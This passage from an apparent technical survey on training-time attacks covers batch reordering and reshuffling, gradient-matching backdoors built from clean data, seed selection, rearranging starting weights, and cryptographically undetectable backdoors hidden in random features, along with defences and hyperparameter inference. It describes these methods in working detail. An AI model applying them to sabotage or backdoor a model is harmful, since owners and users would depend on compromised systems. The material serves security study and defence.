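The experiments used four sequences: from low loss to high, from high to low, alternating between the two ends, and working outwards from the middle. *Batch reordering* moves whole batches without changing their contents. *Batch reshuffling* sorts individual examples, so each batch contains examples with similar losses. Both methods use every example once per epoch.

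Reshuffling individual examples between batches should do more damage than reordering whole batches. The average gradient of 32 random examples varies about 5.7 (√32) times less than the gradient of a single example, so random batches resemble one another and their order matters little. Sorting individual examples undoes much of this averaging.

The experiments used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and AGNews, a collection of news articles to sort by topic. The table gives test accuracy at a batch size of 32, with the range over the four sequences.

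| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AGNews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5% | 75.6% | 90.9% |
| Reordering, replaying the first epoch | 78.2–79.7% | 51.5–54.0% | 90.4–91.8% |
| Reordering, fresh batches each epoch | 89.4–90.3% | 72.4–74.9% | 90.1–91.0% |
| Reshuffling, replaying the first epoch | 26.1–31.0% | 18.0–31.4% | 56.5–89.2% |
| Reshuffling, fresh batches each epoch | 10.6–35.2% | 56.6–62.4% | 49.7–88.5% |

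The training code crops and rotates each CIFAR picture at random as it loads it. When the attacker keeps replaying the batches recorded in the first epoch, the model sees the same crops for the rest of the run. Reordering replayed batches lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 12 percentage points, while reordering fresh batches lowers it by at most 1.1. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from repeating the same crops in the same batches rather than from the order of the batches. A run that replayed the recorded batches in random order could confirm this, but the comparison doesn't include one.

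Batch reordering barely affected accuracy on AGNews in either version. All the results are within a point of normal accuracy, but they come from single runs, and Shumailov and colleagues put the standard deviation on this task at up to 15 points. Reshuffling lowered accuracy on AGNews under three of the four sequences, though the size of the drop is uncertain for the same reason.

The CIFAR-10 figures for reshuffling with replayed batches understate the damage. They come from the best epoch of each run, which was the first, while the attacker was still recording batches and the model was training normally. In almost all later epochs, the model did little better than random guessing. Shumailov and colleagues say the same about CIFAR-100, but they list training accuracy of 96% or more, which is hard to believe after one epoch of ordinary training. This is an availability attack, since an owner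 would notice a model that guesses at random.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a CIFAR-10 model for 100 epochs and tampered with the data order only in the tenth. The most damaging order filled each batch with pictures of a single class, and the model had still not fully recovered 90 epochs later. An attacker needs only the labels to do this, not a surrogate model. A programmer could produce the same order by forgetting to shuffle a dataset stored class by class, so the attack would be easy to pass off as a mistake.

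The effect also occurs in models simpler than neural networks. Shumailov and colleagues fitted a straight line, which has only two weights, to noisy points. When they sorted the points by error and trained on one at a time, the weights kept swinging around the best values. With batches of four, the swings died down.

### An attack on the first hundred examples

A later attack, described in *Let the Neurons Die* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), moves far fewer examples. It exploits a weakness of ReLU, a common type of network unit that passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. A unit whose input is negative for every example always outputs zero and gets no gradient, so it may never recover. The attacker, who knows the model and its starting weights, looks for a short sequence of examples that pushes many units into this state.

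The code builds the sequence one example at a time. For each position, it updates a temporary copy of the model on each unused example from a pool of 5,000 and keeps the example that leaves the smallest sum of weights in the chosen layer. A sequence of 100 takes about 25 million trial updates if the code replays the sequence so far for each candidate, as the published algorithm does. The remaining examples come after this sequence, and nothing in the dataset changes.

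Li and colleagues placed 100 chosen MNIST examples ahead of the other 59,900, which lowered accuracy after five epochs from 95.93% to 95.04%. Sequences of 20, 50 and 75 examples lowered it by 0.54, 0.26 and 0.66 points. They ran each condition once, with one seed, and the loss does not grow steadily with the length of the sequence, so part of it may be chance. Even if none of it is, the largest loss is under one point, for an attacker with full knowledge of the model.

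### A backdoor made from genuine examples

The attacks above only make a model worse. Shumailov and colleagues also describe a batch-order backdoor, which is meant to implant a trigger using only genuine, correctly labelled examples.

It relies on the fact that a batch affects the weights only through its average gradient, and very different batches can have similar averages. The malicious code takes some training pictures, adds the trigger, gives them the attacker's label, and computes the gradient they would produce. It never trains the owner's model on them. Instead it searches for genuine pictures that produce nearly the same gradient:

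minimise ‖∇L(X̂; w) − ∇L(X; w)‖², where X contains only genuine examples

X̂ is the altered batch, X is the genuine one, and w is the current weights. Suppose a model has two weights and the altered batch's gradient is (3, −1). If three genuine batches have gradients (1, 2), (2, 0) and (−1, −1), their squared distances from the altered batch's gradient are 13, 2 and 16, so the code picks the second batch.

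Finding the best possible batch would take far too long, so the code draws 300 candidate batches at random and uses the closest match. The chance that at least one candidate is among the best 1% of possible batches is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. But even a batch in the best 1% may be a poor match in a network with millions of weights. The code also fills up to 30% of each attack batch with randomly drawn examples to preserve the model's ordinary accuracy.

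Some gradients cannot be matched however long the search runs. If every genuine gradient is a multiple of (1, 2), the closest the code can get to a target of (1, 1) is (0.6, 1.2). In a linear classifier, for example, the gradient for a pixel's weight is the error multiplied by the pixel's value. If a corner pixel is zero in every genuine picture, the gradient for its weight is always zero, so no choice of genuine pictures can train the model to respond to a white dot in that corner. Convolutional networks reuse the same weights across the picture, so the limit is less strict for them, but the attacker still depends on what the genuine data contain.

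Shumailov and colleagues tested two triggers on VGG16, an image-recognition network, using CIFAR-10. One is a flag-like pattern across the whole picture, and the other is nine white lines that blot out the top part. Both cover much more of the picture than a sticky note on a stop sign would. The table gives the attack success rate, with the standard deviation across target classes.

| Training | Batch size 32 | Batch size 64 | Batch size 128 |
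|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10.9% ± 1.5 | 9.8% ± 1.3 | 10.0% ± 2.3 |
| Altered pictures and labels | 99.7% ± 0.2 | 99.6% ± 0.2 | 99.7% ± 0.4 |
| Flag, with access to the model | 91.0% ± 13.0 | 77.1% ± 17.0 | 69.5% ± 20.7 |
| Flag, with a surrogate | 56.3% ± 19.6 | 48.8% ± 23.3 | 68.1% ± 18.6 |
| White lines, with access to the model | 33.9% ± 7.4 | 25.0% ± 3.8 | 21.8% ± 4.5 |
| White lines, with a surrogate | 17.6% ± 3.7 | 16.6% ± 4.8 | 16.2% ± 4.0 |

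The paper's summary reports 91% ± 13 for an attacker with access to the model, 68% ± 19 for one without it, and 99% for altered data. The first two figures come from different batch sizes. At the batch size where the attacker with access reached 91%, the attacker without access, who used a surrogate model, reached 56%. The large standard deviations mean that some target classes were much harder to implant than others.

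With the white lines, the surrogate attack did only 6 or 7 points better than ordinary training. The flag worked far better, perhaps because a pattern that covers the whole picture makes it unlike anything in the training data. Shumailov and colleagues say their method controls the model's answer when it makes a mistake. With the flag, a surrogate and batches of 64, the model misclassified 78% of the pictures, and in at least 29% of all cases its answer was neither the right class nor the attacker's. Steering a model's errors towards one class is easier than making a small mark cause an error on an otherwise clear picture.

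Ordinary accuracy stayed between 78% and 83%, close to the 80% to 82% of untampered models.

Larger batches weakened the attack when the attacker had access to the model. This fits the earlier point about averages, since the gradients of large random batches lie closer together and few come near an unusual target. The surrogate results for the flag don't follow this pattern.

The number of attack batches used to get these results is also unclear. In one description, ten attack batches follow ten epochs of normal training. In others, each of the ten epochs includes up to 20 attack batches, and another 80 or 90 come at the end. Shumailov and colleagues say, however, that most models needed only three to five attack batches.

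The same matching method can change the model's answer for one chosen picture, without a trigger. After ten epochs of normal training, three to five attack batches were enough for two of the four networks tested. A third took about ten, and VGG16 took about 50. The models lost at most 10% of their accuracy.

### Text and language models

Shumailov and colleagues also tried the backdoor on text, with a string of 50 commas as the trigger. At a batch size of 32, the success rate was 69% ± 24 with access to the model and 58% ± 20 with a surrogate, compared with 16% ± 11 for ordinary training. At a batch size of 128, it was 5% and 3%. The model averages a text's word vectors and passes the result through two layers, so it ignores word order and is a weak guide to modern language models.

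The attack would also need changes to work on large language model pretraining. The version described here records data during the first epoch, but pretraining often passes over most of its text only once. An attacker with access to the stored text could skip the recording, but computing gradients for 300 candidate batches before each update would take a great deal of computation with a large model. Fine-tuning seems more vulnerable because it uses small datasets for several epochs, though none of these experiments fine-tunes a language model.

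### Whether the model still sees the same data

In batch reordering and reshuffling, the model sees every example exactly once per epoch but in an unusual sequence, as the term "data ordering" suggests. The backdoor instead uses *batch replacement*, in which examples can appear several times or not at all.

Batch replacement changes which data the model learns from. If the code feeds the model one picture 20 times in an epoch and leaves out 19 others, the model trains on a different mixture from the one the owner approved, even though every stored file is intact and every label is correct. The batch-order backdoor therefore shows that someone can implant a trigger by selecting from clean data, but not that reordering alone would be enough.

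The gap may be small, because ten batches of 32 contain only 320 examples, less than 1% of CIFAR-10. An attacker could perhaps hold these back during the last epoch and present them at the end, so that every example still appears once. But the right examples depend on the weights at that moment, so the attacker would have to predict the weights or choose the examples from a reserve of unused pictures. Shumailov and colleagues don't test this.

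Counting how often each example was used would reveal repeats and omissions but would not reveal a change in order alone. To detect reordering, the model's owner would need to fix a random order in advance and check that the training run followed it.

### Order and unequal accuracy between groups

The last examples in a training run can determine how fairly a model treats different groups of people. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (Ganesh, Chang and colleagues, 2023) examines why fairness scores vary so much between training runs that differ only in their random numbers.

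Their main score is average odds, the average of two gaps between groups. Suppose a model predicts whether people have high incomes. Among people who do, it is right for 80% of men and 70% of women, a gap of 10 points. Among people who don't, it wrongly predicts a high income for 10% of men and 6% of women, a gap of 4 points. The score is (10 + 4)/2 = 7, and zero would mean equal treatment by this measure.

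They trained a small network with 64 hidden units to predict income from survey data, using 50 runs for each setting. Varying only the order of the data spread the final fairness scores about as widely as varying both the order and the starting weights, while varying only the starting weights left the scores close together. In runs with the same order but different starting weights, the fairness scores rose and fell together, with an average correlation of about 0.94 across epochs. Overall performance varied much less than fairness.

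Ganesh and colleagues trace this to the most recent updates. The model's predictions are least stable for people from under-represented groups, so the final batches can change many of those predictions. In the case with one weight, the last training examples also had the most effect.

They then showed that deliberately choosing the order for a single epoch could raise or lower a model's accuracy for a particular group, with little effect on overall accuracy. This can make a model fairer, but they point out that an adversary could use it to widen the accuracy gap between groups, even when the training includes measures against bias.

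This gives an attacker more control than sorting by loss, because the attacker chooses which group loses accuracy and overall accuracy hardly changes. The attack uses no trigger, and an owner who measures accuracy for each group would see the difference. If the latest updates outweigh earlier ones, an epoch in normal order should undo much of the effect, so the attacker has to act at the end of training. The damage from Shumailov and colleagues' single bad epoch lasted far longer, but it affected the whole model.

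### How much an attacker can choose

The order of the training examples offers far more choice than a number in a configuration file. Choosing one of M possibilities conveys log₂ M bits of information, so an epoch count from 1 to 100 conveys about 6.6 bits. There are 50,000! ways to order 50,000 examples, so choosing one order conveys about 708,000 bits.

Some of these orders have the same effect, because the order of examples within a batch does not change its gradient. With batches of 32, the figure therefore falls to about 525,000 bits. An attacker who can only move whole batches has 1,563 to arrange, which gives about 14,300 bits.

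These figures are upper limits on what an attacker can select and don't measure control over the finished model. Batch reordering offers more than 2,000 times as many bits as the epoch count, but it hardly changed accuracy on CIFAR-10 once the attacker used fresh batches. Most orders produce models that behave similarly, and an attacker has no quick way to find the exceptions.

The batch-order backdoor attack searched only a small part of the available choices. Picking the best of 300 candidates gives log₂ 300, or about 8.2, bits of selection per attack batch. That is about 80 bits for ten batches and 2,400 for 290, the highest number consistent with descriptions of the attack. A more thorough search might therefore do better, but it would still be limited to gradients that the genuine examples can produce.

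## Initial weights and random numbers

A training run uses the same random number generator to shuffle the examples, set the starting weights and make its other random choices. An attacker with little access may only be able to choose the generator's seed. An attacker with access to the code can also rearrange the starting weights after the generator draws them, or replace the distribution it draws them from. Of these three methods, only replacing the distribution is known to produce a backdoor.

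### Choosing a seed

An attacker who chooses the seed gets a model that honest training could also have produced. The attacker has to train the model n times with different seeds, measure how well each result serves their purpose, and keep the best.

Suppose the attacker wants a model that misreads stop signs. Honest runs misread 5% of them on average, and the rate varies between seeds along a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. For a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, the expected highest rate among n runs is at most

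μ + σ · √(2 ln n)

The actual expected values are a little lower, at about 6.5% for 10 runs, 7.5% for 100, 8.2% for 1,000 and 9.9% for a million. Each tenfold increase in the number of runs adds less than the one before. If σ were zero, more runs would not help, because selection can only exploit differences that already exist between honest runs.

The attacker also needs to measure the rate precisely. On a test set with only 100 stop signs, chance alone moves the measured rate by about 2.2 points, more than twice the real spread between seeds. The worst run's low score would therefore be mostly due to chance in the test.

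Seed selection works better when the attacker targets a single borderline input. If 2% of honest runs approve a particular loan application, the chance that at least one of 100 seeds does so is 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%. If practically every honest run rejects the application, the attacker might never find a seed that approves it. Triggers are closer to this second case. The flag pattern from the data-ordering experiments produced the attacker's answer about 11% of the time after ordinary training. If seeds varied by 1.5 points, as target classes did, the best of 1,000 would produce it only about 16% of the time. These conclusions are inferences from arithmetic, since none of the experiments described here tests seed selection as an attack.

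The data order caused most of the variation in fairness in the income-prediction experiments, so an attacker who wanted an unfair model would do better to search over seeds for the shuffling than over seeds for the starting weights.

The same seed may also give different results each time it is used. Grosse, Trost and colleagues (2019), in *On the security relevance of weights in deep learning*, note that parallel computation on graphics processors changed accuracy by up to 2% between seemingly identical runs. An attacker who only edits the seed in a configuration file may therefore lose the effect they searched for. A dishonest cloud company can avoid this problem by delivering the weights it selected.

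### Rearranging the starting weights

Grosse and colleagues built an attack that rearranges a model's starting weights without changing their values. Like the attack that puts 100 chosen examples first, it works by making ReLU units output zero.

For example, suppose a network has two inputs and two layers of two units, and the generator has drawn the weights −3, −1, 2 and 4 for the first layer. The attacker gives −3 and −1 to one unit, and 2 and 4 to the other. For an input of (0.5, 0.5), the units compute −2 and 3, so after the ReLU step they output 0 and 3. The generator's weights for the second layer are −4, −2, 1 and 5. The attacker attaches the positive weights to the unit that outputs 0 and the negative ones to the unit that outputs 3. The second layer then computes −6 and −12, which both become 0. The same happens for every input with positive values, such as pixel brightness, so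 the network has no gradient to learn from. Because the attacker only rearranges the weights within each layer, their average and spread do not change.

An owner would notice a network that learns nothing, so the attacker leaves a few units working. In the *shift attack*, the code shifts the second layer's weights by s positions, which leaves s units active. Ten active units were enough to learn MNIST normally, and twelve were enough for Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing pictures. With fewer active units, accuracy fell from over 98% to about 50% on MNIST, and from over 90% to slightly more than 50% on Fashion-MNIST. The accuracy of a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 fell from 65% to about 50%. Grosse and colleagues trained 50 networks with different seeds for each setting.

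Another version, the *soft knockout attack*, changes the share of weights that the code treats as small. It gave the attacker much less control. On Fashion-MNIST, networks either failed completely or reached normal accuracy after more epochs.

The loss curve under the shift attack looked normal. To find out whether a puzzled developer would get useful advice, the researchers read answers to 115 relevant questions on two popular programming sites. Most answers put the problem down to a bug, the data or the model's design. Only four might have helped a developer discover the attack, and three of those were about networks that weren't learning at all or whose loss was diverging.

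This overstates how stealthy the attack is. Anyone who knows MNIST would recognise 50% as a failure, so the disguise works only on a task where the owner doesn't know what accuracy to expect. Shuffling the starting weights again would remove the problem, and comparing the average weight of each unit would reveal it. An attacker couldn't plausibly blame chance either. In the MNIST network's first layer, which has 784 inputs and 392 units, a random arrangement would put all the smaller half of the weights in the same half of the units about once in 10^92,500 draws. That is also too rare for anyone to find by trying seeds.

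The shift attack is an availability attack, and the attacker cannot choose which inputs are affected. Grosse and colleagues also tried a much simpler attack, lowering the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.000001. Training on MNIST took longer and reached lower accuracy, which is direct evidence that tampering with one number can spoil a training run.

### Starting weights and robustness

Developers can choose among several standard methods for drawing a model's starting weights, and the choice can affect how vulnerable the trained model is to adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes a model give the wrong answer. Unlike a backdoor trigger, it can work even if no one has tampered with the training.

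Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025), in *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, compared four recipes on an ordinary network trained on MNIST. Accuracy on unaltered images was similar for all of them. The researchers then attacked each model with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the input in the direction that raises the loss while keeping the total change within a limit. With a limit of 0.1, accuracy under attack differed by around 60 percentage points between the best and worst recipes. (The paper's abstract gives a more modest maximum of 50%.)

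Their explanation starts from an upper limit on how far an attack of size ε can move the output of a network with T layers:

γ = ε · Π (2^t · ‖W_0‖ + 2^(t+1) · ‖W_*‖)

The product runs over the layers, t is the number of epochs, W_0 is a layer's starting weights, and W_* is the weights that training approaches. Larger starting weights and more epochs both raise the limit. After only 20 epochs, 2^t exceeds a million, which makes the limit too high to be very informative about the actual model. A tighter version replaces 2 with a number that is close to 1 when the learning rate is small.

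The experiments are better evidence than the formula. Most of them used graph networks, which classify items by their links to other items, such as scientific papers by their citations. Drawing the starting weights from a wider normal distribution made these networks easier to attack, and the differences were 5 to 15 points under the heavier attacks. During training, accuracy under attack rose and then declined, while accuracy on unaltered data levelled off.

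Nobody in these experiments chose a recipe with hostile intent, but an insider could probably weaken a model by changing one line of a configuration file, and ordinary accuracy tests would miss it. Anyone else could attack the weakened model just as easily, so the insider would need something like a secret key to be the only one able to exploit it.

### Hiding a key in the random numbers

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed how to hide a backdoor key by tampering only with the random numbers used in training. The attacker runs the prescribed training program on the owner's data, with correct labels.

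The method applies to learning with random Fourier features. The program first draws m random vectors g_i, whose entries come from the standard normal distribution, and m random numbers b_i between 0 and 1. From these it computes m features of each input x:

φ_i(x) = cos(2π(⟨g_i, x⟩ + b_i))

The random vectors never change. Training finds only a weight w_i for each feature, and the model outputs yes or no according to the sign of Σ w_i · φ_i(x).

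The attacker picks a secret key k, a vector with few non-zero entries. The code then draws each g_i from a distribution that looks almost the same as the normal distribution it replaces, but makes ⟨g_i, k⟩ land very close to a half-integer, such as −1.5, 0.5 or 2.5. After that, the code trains the model without further tampering.

To change the model's answer on any input, the attacker adds k to it. This moves every feature by a whole number of cycles plus half a cycle, and half a cycle turns a cosine into its negative:

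φ_i(x + k) ≈ −φ_i(x)

When every feature changes sign, the sum does too, and so does the answer. For example, suppose g = (0.5, 0.8), b = 0 and k = (1, 0). For x = (0.2, 0.1), the inner product is 0.18 and the feature is cos(2π · 0.18) = 0.43. Adding the key k to x raises the inner product to 0.68, and the feature becomes −0.43.

A key this simple would be easy to spot, because the first entry of every g_i would be a half-integer. The real key is spread over many entries in random proportions. The vectors then lie in thin parallel layers at right angles to the key, which is why cryptographers call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes". Someone who knows the key's direction can see the layers, but from any other direction the vectors appear to follow an ordinary normal distribution.

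Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company could later sell applicants a tiny change to their details that turns a rejection into an approval. Their construction allows a key that alters at most 100 of 10,000 input values.

### What the proof assumes and covers

The guarantee is that no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one, even with all the weights, the training data and the random vectors. It depends on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The problem is to find a grid point, other than the origin, that is unusually close to the origin. Cryptographers believe, but have not proved, that no efficient algorithm can do this for every lattice, even on a quantum computer. They base new encryption standards on closely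 related problems.

If the lattice problem is hard, no fast test for these backdoors can exist, so no scanner can be relied on to catch them. Someone with such a test could take a set of vectors of unknown origin, train a model on top of them, and use the test to tell whether the vectors came from the normal distribution or the layered one. Earlier work proves that an efficient method for telling these distributions apart would also solve the lattice problem.

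The proof covers networks with one hidden layer of fixed random cosine features. It also requires the sum for every input to stay some distance from zero, because the features reverse only approximately. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for a hidden layer of random ReLU units, based on a different assumption about finding a hidden sparse pattern in noisy data. Neither result covers networks whose first layer is later trained, which includes most modern networks. Further training might destroy the pattern, and whether such a backdoor could survive it is an open question.

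The attacker also has less freedom than with a trigger such as a sticky note on a stop sign. Here the trigger is a random vector added to the input, and the input must remain plausible afterwards. Anyone who sees the same input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to recover the trigger.

### An implementation, and a weakness

The theory was published without code. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues built the cosine version with two standard Python libraries in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026). They used inputs of 64 numbers, a key with 10 non-zero entries, 1,200 features and 6,000 training examples.

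The backdoored model classified 68.8% of ordinary inputs correctly, compared with 68.4% for a clean model. Adding the key changed the backdoored model's answer in 86.9% of cases. The rate was below 100% because the inner products were not close enough to half-integers. The total error across the features is at most √m · d^(−b), where d is the number of non-zero entries in the key and b sets how thin the layers are. With m = 1200 and d = 10, this bound is 3.46 for b = 1 and 0.035 for b = 3. Setting b to 3 raised the success rate to at least 99.8%.

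Six statistical comparisons of the backdoored and clean models found no significant difference. Collins and colleagues also compared two clean models and again found none. This second result shows only that the comparisons didn't produce a false positive, although they present it as a check that the comparisons were sensitive enough. They warn that their models, with inputs of at most 128 numbers, have no cryptographic guarantee, because the lattice problem is hard only when the dimensions are large enough. A determined analyst might well find a key this small.

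A more serious problem is that a random vector, used in place of the key, also changed the answer in 48.9% of cases. The key has a length of about 6.3, so a random vector of the same length typically moves each feature by several cycles and leaves it at an arbitrary point, which makes the new answer close to random. The key changes the answer more reliably, but if repeated attempts are independent, someone without it who tries five random vectors has a 97% chance of changing the answer at least once.

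This agrees with Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), who criticise the cosine construction in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* because an efficient attacker without the key can do better than the key's owner. The proof that nobody can detect the key still stands, but the key gives its owner less exclusive power than the original paper suggests.

### Extensions to deeper networks

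Bogdanov and colleagues describe a construction that gives the key's owner an exclusive power and works in deep networks. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input values into a much smaller number of values. The later layers can train normally, provided they neither shrink nor stretch the differences between inputs too much. Inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

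The attacker changes only how the program draws the first layer's random weights. This gives the attacker a key z such that the model's outputs for x and x + z are almost the same. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can efficiently find two inputs whose outputs are comparably close. The attacker's advantage grows roughly as 2^(n/m), so it is very large when the first layer compresses its input strongly.

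Strong compression also makes tampering harder to detect. If a layer compresses n values into m, even a detector with unlimited computing power can beat guessing by at most about √(m/n), ignoring slowly growing factors. For a layer that compresses 100 values into one, this is about 0.1. In a small demonstration on Fashion-MNIST, an altered picture of a boot produced an output much closer to the original's than a picture of another boot did.

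This backdoor hides differences between inputs rather than reversing answers as the cosine backdoor does. It could help an attacker get an altered input past a system that compares outputs, but not choose a wrong label.

Other recent work uses image classifiers closer to everyday ones, but it edits weights after training instead of tampering with the training settings. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* that their edited models are hard to distinguish from a reference model. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) object in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that this reference model is itself a version of the original with added noise. They only conjecture that their own backdoor is undetectable.

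### Backdoors that use digital signatures

The 2022 paper also describes a construction that people easily confuse with tampered randomness. It adds a small signature-checking program to the network. A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, but that anyone can check. The program treats one part of the input as a message and another part as its signature, and overrides the model's answer if the signature is valid.

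This works with any model, and seeing some signed inputs doesn't help an outsider forge new ones. The backdoor can also survive further training by gradient descent. The signature check never succeeds on ordinary inputs, so the gradient for its weights can be zero, in which case training doesn't change them.

But the guarantee is much weaker, because it only covers someone who can do no more than submit inputs and read answers. Someone who reads the network's weights may find the signature checker. The attack also changes the network itself, so it provides no evidence about what an attacker can do through random numbers alone.

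### Why poisoned labels cannot do the same

Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that random numbers can carry a secret that poisoned labels cannot. Suppose an attacker uses labelled examples to teach a model a secret rule that decides which inputs are triggers. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training program and learn the rule too, so any rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the model.

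Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights are consistent with this. When the rule depended on one secret position in the input, the attack and the defender's reconstruction succeeded together. When the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem, neither did better than chance.

The argument assumes that the defender can get enough examples of triggers, which may be the hardest part in practice. It also assumes that the starting weights, settings and random numbers contain no information about the rule. The cosine backdoor violates the second assumption because the key enters through the random vectors, so the model never has to learn it from examples.

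### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An owner who cannot detect a backdoor may still prevent or disable it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client supply the random numbers, or that several servers generate them together. In a simple version, each server commits to a secret number before seeing the others' numbers, and the program uses the sum, wrapped round to a fixed range. The sum is random if at least one server is honest. This method would also stop a trainer from selecting a favourable seed. A proof that the trainer ran the right program on the right data does not rule out tampering if the trainer still picks the random numbers.

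Requiring a seed for a trusted generator would also help. Even in Collins and colleagues' looser setting, an honest vector passes their half-integer test for a given key only about one time in five. The chance that 1,200 honest vectors all pass is about 1 in 10^839, so an attacker could not realistically find a seed that produces 1,200 passing vectors.

The 2022 paper analyses randomised smoothing as a defence for a model that is already finished. The method adds random noise to an input several times and averages the model's answers. If the noise is much larger than the key, adding the key makes little difference. But an attacker who knows the noise level can prepare a larger key, and the owner cannot keep raising the noise without ruining the model's ordinary accuracy.

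In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) describe a different approach, which removes implanted behaviour without having to detect it. They compare it to washing one's hands. Smoothing queries the model only at points near the suspicious input, and an attacker can corrupt that whole neighbourhood. Their method queries the model across the range of normal inputs, where a model with good average accuracy must mostly be right.

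Suppose the correct output is always three times the input, but a backdoored model answers 100 for an input of 10. The defender picks a random number, say 4, and instead gives the model 4 and 6, which add up to 10. The answers, 12 and 18, add up to 30, which is correct. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common result protects against an occasional bad answer.

The method requires knowing how the correct labels for different inputs relate. The proofs cover cases where the correct labels lie close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. There is no comparable rule for using the labels of unrelated photographs to work out whether a photograph shows a stop sign.

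## Inferring the training settings from the finished weights

A company that trains a model for a customer may hand over a training recipe with the weights, such as "Adam, learning rate 0.001, ten epochs, weight decay 0.01". A customer who doubts the recipe could try to check it against the weights. Estimating the settings from a finished model is called hyperparameter inference, and researchers have done it with some success on small networks.

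The simple models from earlier sections show that it isn't always possible to infer the training settings from the finished weights. In the example with one training point, gradient descent and the sign rule ended at different weights, so anyone who knows that the trainer used one of these two rules can tell which it was. But gradient descent ends at the same weights for every learning rate low enough for training to converge, so no one can tell from the weights which of those rates the trainer used.

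Stopping training early leaves a trace in the weights, but a lower learning rate can leave nearly the same one. The traffic-sign model learned almost the same weights in 50 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 as in 5,000 steps at 0.001. A customer could estimate the product of the learning rate and the number of steps from these weights, but not either number separately.

### Training a second model to recognise the settings

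No simple formula links a neural network's training settings to its weights, so researchers learn the link from examples. They train many networks with known settings, then use some of those networks to train another model to predict the settings from the weights. They test this model on the remaining networks.

In *Classifying the classifier*, Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020) trained 16,000 small image classifiers with randomly chosen settings. The architecture also varied in 13,000 of them, which had between 20,000 and 390,000 weights. The other 3,000 shared one architecture with 92,868 weights. To examine these 3,000, the researchers built a classifier with about 11 million weights, over 100 times as many as each of them had.

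The classifier predicted six properties. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time for the dataset, 33% for the optimizer, and 50% for whether the training code randomly altered the images. It would be right 25% of the time for the activation function (the rule that turns a unit's input into its output), the method of drawing the starting weights, and the batch size. The paper plots the classifier's accuracies without listing them, but describes them as fairly high for every property except batch size.

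Batch size may be hard to infer because its effect resembles that of the learning rate, which varied 25-fold between networks. Eilertsen and colleagues did not try to predict the learning rate. They also stopped each run automatically, so they did not set the number of epochs.

A much simpler classifier using 480 summary statistics of the weights did nearly as well at inferring the dataset, the optimizer and the activation function. Most of its information about the optimizer came from the biases (constants that units add to their inputs) in the convolutional layers. Another classifier did well with only 5,000 consecutive weights, about 5% of an average network.

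### Numerical settings are harder to infer

Schürholt, Kostadinov and Borth (2021), in *Hyper-Representations*, did try to predict the learning rate and other numerical settings. They used existing collections of image classifiers with 4,970 weights each, trained on four datasets. One model learned to compress a network's weights into a short summary, without using the settings. A linear model then predicted each setting from the summary. They scored the predictions with

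R² = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the true values)

R² is 0% for always guessing the average and 100% for perfect predictions. The last column of the table converts R² into the typical error, as a share of the error from always guessing the average.

| Setting | R² across the four datasets | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch | 50–53% | 68–71% |
| Learning rate | 37–49% | 71–79% |
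| Dropout rate | 23–38% | 79–88% |
| Share of the dataset used | 16–35% | 80–92% |
| Strength of the L2 penalty | 20–28% | 85–89% |

These predictions are only slightly better than guessing. They might reveal an extreme change to the learning rate but would probably miss a modest one.

A linear model that used the raw weights identified the optimizer in 73% to 80% of cases and the method used to set the starting weights in 91% to 96%. The second result is probably too optimistic for an audit. All the networks in a collection shared one random seed, so each method always produced the same starting weights, and the model may have learned to recognise what was left of them. Schürholt and colleagues found that varying the seed made the method much harder to predict. In a collection of tiny networks with 100 weights and 100 different seeds, their best result was to identify which of six methods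 had been used in 47% of cases, compared with about 17% for guessing.

In the tiny networks, one setting was also much harder to estimate when the others were unknown. When only the seed varied, R² for the epoch was 97%. When the learning rate, the activation function and the method of drawing the starting weights varied too, it fell to 17%. A customer who trusts the rest of the recipe could therefore check the number of epochs fairly well, but an attempt to check the whole recipe at once is much less likely to work.

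The best results for larger networks come from the easier situation, where the networks share an architecture and a learning-rate schedule. In *Towards Scalable and Versatile Weight Space Learning*, Schürholt, Mahoney and Borth (2024) predicted the training epoch of image classifiers with about 12 million weights, with an R² between 98% and 99.9% on three datasets. This doesn't show that anyone could infer the epoch of a model whose training recipe is unknown.

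Cost is another obstacle, because the second model needs hundreds or thousands of example networks similar to the delivered one, and hardly any customer could afford to train that many large language models. For a small fine-tuning job, a customer might be able to afford a few hundred trial runs, but this is an inference. Using example networks trained on a different task may not work either. Schürholt and colleagues tried to predict how much worse a network does on new data than on its training data, and a predictor fitted to networks for handwritten digits ranked CIFAR-10 networks almost at random. None of these experiments uses a language model.

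### Detecting private training

One change to the learning rule leaves a much clearer trace. Differential privacy is a guarantee that no single record has much influence on the result of training. If D and D′ are datasets that differ in one record, then for every set O of possible results

P(training on D gives a result in O) ≤ e^ε · P(training on D′ gives a result in O) + δ

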